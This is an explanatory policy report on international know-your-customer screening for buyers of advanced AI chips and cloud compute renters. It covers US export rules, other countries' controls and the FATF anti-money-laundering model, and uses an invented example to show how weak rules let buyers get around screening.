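# International standards for screening AI chip buyers and cloud computing customers

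## Who buys and rents AI chips, and what screening them means

Customer screening, or know-your-customer (KYC), means checking who a buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for, before a sale and throughout the business relationship. Banks have long had to do this to keep criminals from moving money. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have been applying the idea to computing power, especially advanced AI chips, which are processors so capable of training or running large AI models that they fall under export controls.

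A customer can buy such chips or rent time on them from a compute provider, a firm that runs data centres and lets others use its machines over a network. Renting is commonly called cloud computing, or remote access in export policy. Both markets are international. A US company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian data centre runs for a customer in a fourth country. Checks that one state requires can therefore fail because another state does not require similar ones, which is the main reason for wanting a common standard. The usual model is the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

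### The path of one chip

The US company Nvidia designs data-centre chips such as the H200 but does not manufacture them. It sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The foundry or a specialist packaging company then joins the finished silicon to its memory.

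The foundry knows the designer and usually not much beyond that. Checking the designer is still worthwhile, because a buyer whom the rules exclude could order chips through an unknown design company. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses this risk. It is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips. A foundry that wants to export a chip made with an advanced process must presume that it is a controlled AI chip, and the customer's word alone cannot rebut this. The foundry needs either an approved or authorised designer to vouch for the chip's performance, or a chip with few enough transistors, generally under 30 billion, and a count attested by the foundry itself or an approved packaging company.

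After that the chip is Nvidia's to sell, and it becomes harder to track. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by a research organisation that tracks AI computing, chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers and has no plans to run them. The server maker knows who ordered the servers, but if the buyer is a reseller, it knows only what the reseller chooses to tell it about the client.

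A data-centre operator that rents out its chips can see much more, because it deals with its customers every day. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider has billing details and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. From these it can probably work out how much computing a customer has used, and whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

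A cloud provider's customer may also be a middleman. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller specialist providers and rents it out to its own customers. In these cases, only Microsoft deals directly with the user. Renting is normal even for leading AI developers. As of early 2026, other companies owned the vast majority of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic used.

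### What the screener checks

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI when Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a detailed scheme for computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Most later discussion draws on their proposal, which responded to a gap in US policy. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

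A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought this was a mistake. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a provider can cut off a rental at any moment and knows how much each customer is using. US providers would also lose market share under a ban, while Chinese customers built their own capacity or found it elsewhere. They preferred to allow supervised rentals, with the option of targeted restrictions.

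Their scheme borrows its parts from banking:

- Identity. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and checks them against government registries.
- Ownership. It finds the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer behind any companies in between. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition: anyone who exercises substantial control over the company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it.
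- Purpose. The customer gives a general account of what the computing is for, and the provider looks into anyone to whom the customer sublets.
- Continued monitoring. The provider watches for a customer that buys far more than its stated project needs, or whose usage looks like training when it said it would only run a finished model.
- Refusal. The provider denies or withdraws access where the rules require it, and keeps records of what it provided and what it denied.
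- Reporting. It tells the government about customers that fit a high-risk profile, for example because they appear on a sanctions list, cannot explain their funding or ask for much more computing than today's leading models need.

Purpose is the weakest of these. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can collect a statement of intended use but will often struggle to verify it, and some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to prevent them from seeing what customers run. Monitoring works for rentals but hardly at all for sales. A server maker can ask every question on the list before it ships, but afterwards it has no billing records to monitor and cannot shut the servers off.

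The full checks would apply only above a threshold of total computation. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at roughly the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. Providers could apply it without inspecting customers' work, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For customers whose needs grow, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the checks happen before the customer crosses it.

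### Measuring a chip

Rules on chip sales need a threshold of their own, to separate the chips that matter from the ones in games consoles and laptops. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). AI models consist largely of this calculation. The industry counts it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. In the agency's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with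 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16). If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Datasheet figures like this one already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the 2 is built in, and the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The TPP rule ignores such shortcuts.)

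A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled class. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls in this class if its performance is high enough for its area of silicon. Without this second rule, buyers could get round the limit by wiring together many small, dense chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a higher threshold of 21,000. In January 2026 it became possible to export chips below that threshold to China, subject to a limit on memory speed and a list of conditions. The H200 qualifies. Google's TPUv7 would not, because its TPP is around 36,000. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's figures, which show the TPUv7 doing about 2.3 times as many operations as Nvidia's H100, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the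 H200.

### The vocabulary of export control

In US law, an export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of the same item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) is a change in who has the item or how it is used within one foreign country. US rules can apply to all three, so they can still cover a chip after it has left the United States. Diversion is the general term for controlled chips, or access to them, passing to someone the rules exclude.

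A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Officials review applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. They consider the end user (whoever will finally have the item) and the end use (what it is for). A company on the Entity List, a US register of restricted parties, needs a licence for items that others could buy without one.

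Country group D:5 is the US list of countries under an American arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau in much the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the review policy depend on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, as well as on the customer's location. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Beijing therefore faces a presumption of denial. The January 2026 change left this in place. Oddly, an application to send H200s to a company in China may now get a case-by-case review, while an application to send them to the same company's subsidiary abroad does not.

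Most of this vocabulary describes chips that move. It fits remote access poorly, because the chip stays where it is and only the results of its work cross a border. National rules have started to address this. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 policy, for instance, the buyer in China must itself screen its remote users. The exporter must also list any remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran.

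### Three different aims

People favour screening for different reasons, and the reason affects whom a seller or cloud provider should check and what it should do with the findings.

One aim of screening is to deny computing power to a rival state. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced chips train AI models that can improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Screening for this purpose means checking customers' nationality, ownership and military ties, and suppliers must refuse those who fail. Egan and Heim do not think a few chips would change anything in China, but small orders still matter because a buyer can combine many of them.

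Another aim is to stop criminals and terrorists from using rented computers for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons. A customer's nationality and size are weak indicators of this risk. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little computing, so their threshold would miss them. Preventing misuse calls for light checks on a great many customers. A 2021 US executive order on malicious cyber activity took this approach. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify account holders' identities, whatever the size of the account. Egan and Heim suggest basic identity checks for everyone and the full set of checks for the largest users.

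The remaining aim is to let governments know about very large AI training runs. The customers are mostly well-known companies, often in the provider's own country, and the purpose is not necessarily to refuse them service. Heim and colleagues argue that governments currently depend on what AI developers report about themselves, and that compute providers could independently check those reports. To do this, a provider needs to know how much computing a customer has used in total and for what kind of work, but mostly does not need to know the customer's nationality.

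A standard written for one of these aims may do little for the others. Its aim also affects who would sign up. A government that wants to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China might well accept checks against terrorism, or the reporting of huge training runs, but object to a rule meant to keep chips from Chinese companies.

### How a refused buyer gets its chips anyway

An invented example shows why buyers can get around one country's checks. Orrin Systems, which has its headquarters in a D:5 country, asks a US server maker for 4,000 H200s. The server maker traces Orrin's owners, finds a link to the military and refuses.

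Orrin can now try a reseller in a second country, where the law does not require resellers to ask about their clients. The reseller orders the same servers. The American firm screens the reseller, finds a real business with respectable owners, and ships the servers. Passing them on to Orrin would be a re-export and would need a US licence, but US officials could act only if they heard about it, and the reseller's own government is not checking for such transfers.

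Orrin could instead set up a subsidiary in a third country, with a local lawyer as director. US rules would still count the ultimate parent against the subsidiary, but to apply them the seller has to identify that parent. If the third country keeps no register of beneficial owners, the seller may find only the lawyer.

Orrin's easiest course may be to buy nothing and rent 4,000 chips from a provider in a fourth country, which acquired them lawfully. If that provider asks awkward questions, Orrin can rent 1,000 chips from each of four providers, none of which sees an especially large customer. Bankers know this trick as structuring. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts, and Egan and Heim expect the same with computing. (Splitting has a technical cost, since developers prefer one large, tightly connected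 cluster for training a big model.)

The American server maker in this story acted correctly, but its refusal had no effect because other sellers and providers didn't know of it and had no duty to ask the same questions. Stricter checks in the United States alone would not have helped much, and Egan and Heim warn that a purely American scheme could drive customers who value their privacy to providers in countries with looser rules, weakening both US oversight and the US industry. Heim and colleagues go further and write that the success of their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption".

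### How concentrated the supply is

How many countries and firms would have to take part depends on where the chips are. Manufacturing is the simple case because TSMC dominates it. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei supplies a small but growing share.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. These figures are not shares of the cloud market, since the companies use many of the chips for their own products. The customers are more varied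 than the owners. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably does not go to the few frontier developers.

So rules that bound five American companies would cover most of the world's AI chips. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses each chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. If the five companies hold 71% of that, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents belong to others, including Chinese firms, independent AI developers and smaller cloud providers. One per cent of this remainder would be about 50,000, and the data centres that trained the advanced models of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips. A customer refused by the five companies could therefore get a similar number elsewhere, if it had enough money, even if only a small part of the remaining market would serve it.

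In May 2025, the latest date with a breakdown by country, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The country shares may have changed since then. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. It describes the US lead as fragile because electricity and permits are limited at home and the Gulf states are eager to compete. The shares are also based on where the machines are. American cloud companies often build abroad, and a cluster that one of them runs in the Gulf counts towards the host country's share, even though the US government can regulate the company that owns it.

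## The screening rules countries already have

Governments control advanced AI chips mainly through export law, which they designed for goods that cross borders. Some also make cloud providers identify their customers, usually to stop fraud or hacking, regardless of how much computing power they rent. Since November 2026, suppliers and data centres abroad have needed a US licence if the chips will give companies from China and other listed countries a large amount of computing power. No other country appears to have a similar rule.

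US rules apply unusually widely outside the United States because, under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with US technology or software can count as a US item. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore require a licence for a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre.

### Why cloud rentals fell outside US export law

Until November 2026, US officials did not treat renting out computing power as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. The bureau also did not count it as an export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code, licence key or controlled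 technology.

This made sense when governments worried that a rival might copy a machine or a program. It makes less sense for AI, because a customer can train a model on someone else's chips and download it without ever obtaining the chips.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department first tried to extend screening to cloud customers using emergency powers against hacking. In January 2024 it proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. The department took comments until April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule.

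US cloud providers would have had to write a customer identification programme and use it to work out which of their customers were foreign. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of their services would have had to do the same, and the US providers would have had to drop any that didn't.

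The duty to verify identity applied to accounts of any size, as in the 2021 order. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers whose training runs could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. That second duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in force, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identity requirement.

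Even if the rule had been finished, it would have left a large gap, because it would have covered only American providers and their resellers. An independent provider in Malaysia with many Nvidia chips would have had no duties under it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

The Biden administration's other attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, attached conditions to the chips themselves. The administration published it in January 2025, in its last week in office, and the rule has since been formally withdrawn. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a licensing system with three tiers of countries: close allies were exempt, most other countries had a presumption of approval, and China and similar destinations had a presumption of denial.

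The rule was also meant to restrict China's use of data centres in other countries. For example, according to a summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' alerts, exporters using one of the licence exceptions needed a certification that covered cloud access as well as the hardware. For shipments with a cumulative total processing performance (TPP) above 253 million, about 16,000 H200s, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to receive the certification before the first export.

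Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply in full. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. At the same time, the bureau issued guidance listing warning signs of diversion, such as a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space for the servers it was ordering. In another document, the bureau warned that existing controls could already require a licence when a supplier knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was advice on existing law and created no general duty to screen cloud customers.

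The announcement also left it unclear whether the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered older provisions that the rule had absorbed. One was the 2023 licence requirement based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months.

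On 31 May 2026 the bureau answered that it did not. The requirement had applied all along, so a seller that had read the 2025 announcement too generously could have skipped the check on its customer's ultimate parent for a year. Some data centres might have received chips without a licence they needed. The bureau told "bona fide operators" that they could keep using these chips until further notice, but its guidance did not define that phrase, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.

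Ownership rules have also been unstable. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on Entity List companies to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more. Without the rule, a customer owned by a listed company can pass a check of its name against the list. After trade talks with China, the White House suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Unless Washington extended the suspension, the rule is back in force.

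### Customer screening as a condition of chip sales to China

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is in force. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to sell chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. Some of the conditions for approval protect American buyers. The United States must have enough supply, and the total processing performance of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to confirm their performance.

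The licence also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users. If the buyer fails to do so, the bureau can refuse the next shipment.

The weakness is that the company doing the screening is in China, where US officials cannot easily inspect it. The Chinese government may also want some of the excluded users to have access.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most US export rules. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

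The Act would not make anyone screen customers until the department wrote rules under it. Its main effect would be to give those rules a stronger legal basis. Under the present statute, the department has to connect a restriction on cloud computing to the export or transfer of an item, and a company could argue in court that renting out a chip is neither.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

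The administration went ahead without the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, and the agency may still change it. (The rule refers to "super intelligence" where most people would write AI, because a recent executive order replaced the term.)

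The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules.

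The central provision requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, knowing that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H200s.

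Under the rule, the bureau will review applications for such rentals case by case rather than ban them, so it could allow a Chinese retailer's project and refuse one from a company with military ties. This is closer to the supervised rentals that Egan and Heim favoured in 2023 than to the ban they opposed, although it is not yet clear how many licences the bureau will grant.

Consider Orrin Systems, the invented company from a D:5 country that failed an American server maker's checks. Suppose that the server maker now sells 5,000 H200s to a data-centre operator in Norway:

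- If the server maker knows that the operator will rent 4,000 of them to Orrin, it needs a licence before it ships.
- If the operator signs Orrin as a customer a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer within Norway. The operator then needs the licence, even if it bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with the American company.
- If Orrin rents through a reseller in another country, the duty still applies, because the rule covers indirect access as well as direct access.

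So the duty moves with the chip to whoever decides how to use it.

Splitting the order would still be possible, but harder than before. A customer could stay under the threshold by renting about 670 H200s from each of six independent data centres, but not by renting 1,000 from each of four. The rule also addresses a single operator that spreads a customer's computing over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they provide to D:5 customers separate from the rest.

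US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up only a small share of its value. The new rule removes this exemption where there is knowledge of a prohibited use, so in that case it still covers a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip.

### What companies must find out about their customers

Under the rule, data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

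Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the provider has to search more widely than that. For example, if a Chinese shareholder owns 30% of a cloud customer in Singapore, the shareholding alone does not make China the company's headquarters. The provider still has to discover the shareholding, and should then ask whether the shareholder appoints the directors or whether the Singapore office is only an address.

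How thoroughly a company must investigate its customers depends partly on how the rules define "knowledge". In US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company ignores facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that never asks about ownership therefore cannot safely plead ignorance, and is in a much worse position than one that asks and properly checks the papers it receives but is deceived by convincing forgeries.

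For most compute providers outside the United States, this is a new kind of work. Exporters of controlled goods have long employed staff to check end users, while cloud companies typically checked that customers could pay. The rule is narrower than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. It applies to companies connected with listed countries, so it does not require basic identity checks on all customers and would not cover a terrorist group with a small account and no link to those countries.

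### Recommender systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced models. The exemption also has a commercial reason, since Chinese retailers and social media companies run large services abroad and would otherwise need licences to keep serving their users from local data centres.

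The exemption depends on the customer's purpose, and checking purpose is the weakest part of customer screening. Recommender systems also need training and can run on the same chips as language models, so a provider may have little more than the customer's word. A Chinese company with a real video app could rent chips for its recommendations and secretly use some of them for something else. Checking this would take either technical evidence about the workload or a customer willing to let an auditor inspect its systems.

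A data centre that was providing significant computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The wording points to the bureau's main means of putting pressure on a foreign company, which is cutting off its supply of new chips. A separate 30-day provision protects some shipments already in transit.

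The rule's effect on past arrangements is less clear. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave D:5 companies remote access. Operators had relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions. If the bureau now treats some of those deployments as violations, it will be harder to persuade foreign companies that following its current guidance will protect them in the future.

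### Five more countries, foundries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster says the rule restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries that the United States considers a security risk.

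The requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the transactions. Stan says the exempt companies report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without an individual licence, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there cannot. The exemption covers only the destination, so the rule on remote access would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company.

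Customs officers can easily check whether a company has a US parent, but this is a poor measure of how well the company screens its customers. A careful Singaporean provider has to wait for a licence that a careless American one does not need. The test also gives foreign governments a reason to see the rule as help for American cloud companies, while the US government is threatening trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

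The new rule also tightens the checks at chip factories. Foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that advanced chips are controlled since the Bureau of Industry and Security published its due diligence rule in January 2025. The new rule keeps that presumption but allows fewer ways to overcome it for chips from designers without approved or authorised status. Those ways depend on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese design firm that opens an office in Malaysia should get closer scrutiny than before.

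The November rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule. It removes most of that rule's text, including a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The two parts it keeps are a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips before delivery to the final customer, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Without that scope, much of the new licensing system would not cover chips made in Taiwan.

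### What other countries' laws cover

Other countries can use export laws to stop a shipment of chips, but few can do much to stop a customer from renting chips through the cloud. Most of their lists of controlled goods come directly or indirectly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees which dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, its members should control. Countries also have catch-all controls, which let officials require a licence for an unlisted item if it may end up in a weapons programme or, in some countries, with a foreign military.

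The table compares the main general rules. It leaves out temporary orders, and ministries can add goods to their lists at short notice.

| Jurisdiction | Chip sales abroad | Re-export and resale | Remote access | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence for certain countries, and for buyers with a D:5 or Macau parent anywhere | Covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country | Licence above 12 million TPP for D:5 and Macau companies using data centres abroad | Exporters, foreign foundries and data centres |
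| Malaysia | Permit for US-origin high-performance AI chips since July 2025 | Covers chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, but not ordinary resale inside it | No general control | Exporter or shipper |
| Singapore | Permit for listed goods and goods for weapons of mass destruction | Covers re-export, transit and transhipment of such goods in defined cases | No general control | Exporter, shipper or broker |
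| South Korea | Permit for listed goods, with a catch-all for suspected weapons uses | Covers transit, transhipment and brokering in defined cases | No general control | Exporter or broker |
| Japan | Licence for listed goods, with a catch-all | Relies largely on end-use promises from the buyer | No general control | Exporter, under binding compliance standards |
| Taiwan | Permit for listed goods and risky end users | Declared use and user may not change without approval | No general control | Exporter |
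| European Union | Licence from a member state for listed goods, with a catch-all | Most goods move freely inside the EU; leaving it counts as an export | Ban on high-performance computing services to Russian entities | Exporter, or service provider under sanctions |
| United Kingdom | Licence for listed goods, with a catch-all | Covers some transit and brokering | No general control | Exporter or broker |
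| China | Licence for listed goods, with a catch-all | Claims authority over some re-exports | Identity checks on cloud users, with no export test | Exporter; cloud provider for identity |
| India | Licence for listed goods, with a catch-all | Covers transit and brokering in defined cases | Records of cloud customers' identity, ownership and purpose, with no export test | Exporter; cloud provider for records |

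Among the Asian hosts of large data centres, Malaysia has moved furthest towards a specific rule on AI chips. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving US-origin high-performance AI chips through the country needed a permit. The ministry relied on the catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires at least 30 days' notice, while it considered adding the chips to the main list. The measure covers servers that arrive in Johor and are then sent to China, but not servers that Chinese companies use while the hardware stays in Johor.

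Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods on its own list and goods meant for weapons of mass destruction. Breaking a foreign country's export rule is not in itself an offence under the Act. When Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, it used fraud law, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where the servers would end up. If a supplier never asks for a statement about the end user, there may be no lie to prosecute.

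American allies further up the supply chain could probably use their existing powers to control more AI chips than they do now. In July 2023, Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to add 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar group. That September, the Netherlands added controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, using a clause in the EU's dual-use regulation that allows national measures for public security. Britain added its own controls on some semiconductor and quantum technology in 2024.

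Taiwan is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but bases its export control list on the EU's. Its Foreign Trade Act requires exporters of strategic high-tech goods to declare the actual use and end user, and forbids changing either without approval. In June 2025, Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted entities, so Taiwanese suppliers need approval to sell them controlled goods. South Korea has traditionally tied its control list to the international export control groups, so adding items on its own is harder to justify than in Japan. It could still apply its catch-all controls to individual transactions with a suspicious buyer.

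In the EU, the dual-use regulation sets common rules, but each member state issues its own licences. The Commission's 2025 update to the EU control list included some advanced computing circuits and assemblies, so exporters now have to check each chip against those entries as well as the American ones. The UK runs a separate system and has applied its military end-use control to China since 2022. An exporter in either place can therefore need a licence for a chip that is not on the ordinary control list.

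Export laws in these countries are harder to apply to services. They usually cover the electronic transfer of software and technology, but a customer who rents a chip receives neither the chip nor its design. In October 2025 the EU used its sanctions powers to ban the provision of high-performance computing and AI services to Russian entities. European law can therefore be used to restrict remote access, at least when all the member states agree to make a country a sanctions target. Doing that to China would be a far larger political decision than adding a chip to a control list.

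China and India have rules that look more like ordinary customer screening. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers to obtain users' real identities. Directions that India's cybersecurity agency issued the same year go further, requiring cloud providers and data centres to record customers' validated names and addresses, ownership structure, period of hire and purpose for using the service, and to keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. This is close to what Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect. But neither country requires providers to refuse customers because of their ultimate parent company or to report customers for renting thousands of chips.

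### Where the rules do not meet

The biggest gap is in the countries that host the machines. If a Malaysian provider rents 4,000 H200s to Orrin without a US licence, it breaks American law but probably not Malaysian law. Malaysian officials then have no clear basis for demanding the customer's records, and US officials have to find out about the rental from abroad. US officials can threaten to cut off the provider's supply of new Nvidia chips, but that threat would matter much less to a provider planning to buy its next chips from Huawei.

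Countries also disagree about what makes a customer risky. Under American rules, a subsidiary's risk depends on its ultimate parent, wherever the subsidiary is. Under most other export laws, risk depends first on the destination and the intended use. A Japanese company that sells servers to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese group has not exported anything, so it normally needs no licence under Japanese export law. Under US rules, the same sale can be a controlled transfer within Japan, so the seller cannot run one check that satisfies both governments.

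Countries also differ in which machines trigger a check. The Wassenaar list covers powerful computers, but it measures their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia has built some recent AI chips with very little 64-bit capacity. A server can therefore be far above the American threshold but below the Wassenaar one. Countries that copy the Wassenaar list without adding an AI measure may control an old supercomputer but not a new AI server.

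The United States has a gap too. The November licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a data centre in Texas that rents a Chinese company chips that never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the Texan provider identify the customer, but it never became law. The US government now expects a provider in Norway to investigate its customers' owners more thoroughly than it generally requires of a provider at home.

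## How the anti-money-laundering standard is built

Banks once had the same problem. In the 1980s, a drug trafficker whom an American bank refused could deposit cash in a country where banks asked no questions, then wire it to New York as an ordinary foreign payment. Governments responded by creating the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standard now covers more than 200 jurisdictions. (FATF prefers that word to "countries" because places such as Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands write their own financial rules without being states.)

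### How a small group's rules spread

The G7 founded FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. According to the legal reference site LatestLaws, the first members were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries. Their job was to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments had tried and propose further measures. Within a year they had written 40 Recommendations. After the attacks of September 2001, FATF added special recommendations on terrorist financing. In 2012 it merged these into the original 40 and also began to cover the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

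Each government promises to put the Recommendations into its own law and chooses the wording. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies them and no court enforces them. This makes the standard fairly easy to change, because FATF needs only the agreement of its members at one of its three meetings a year. It also means that a government can ignore most of the standard without breaking international law.

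FATF's policy is to limit membership to strategically important financial centres and reach other countries through regional bodies, according to *FATF Recommendations*, an outline on a law blog. FATF (2026) lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members. Most countries that are important to the chip trade belong, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Malaysia and Singapore.

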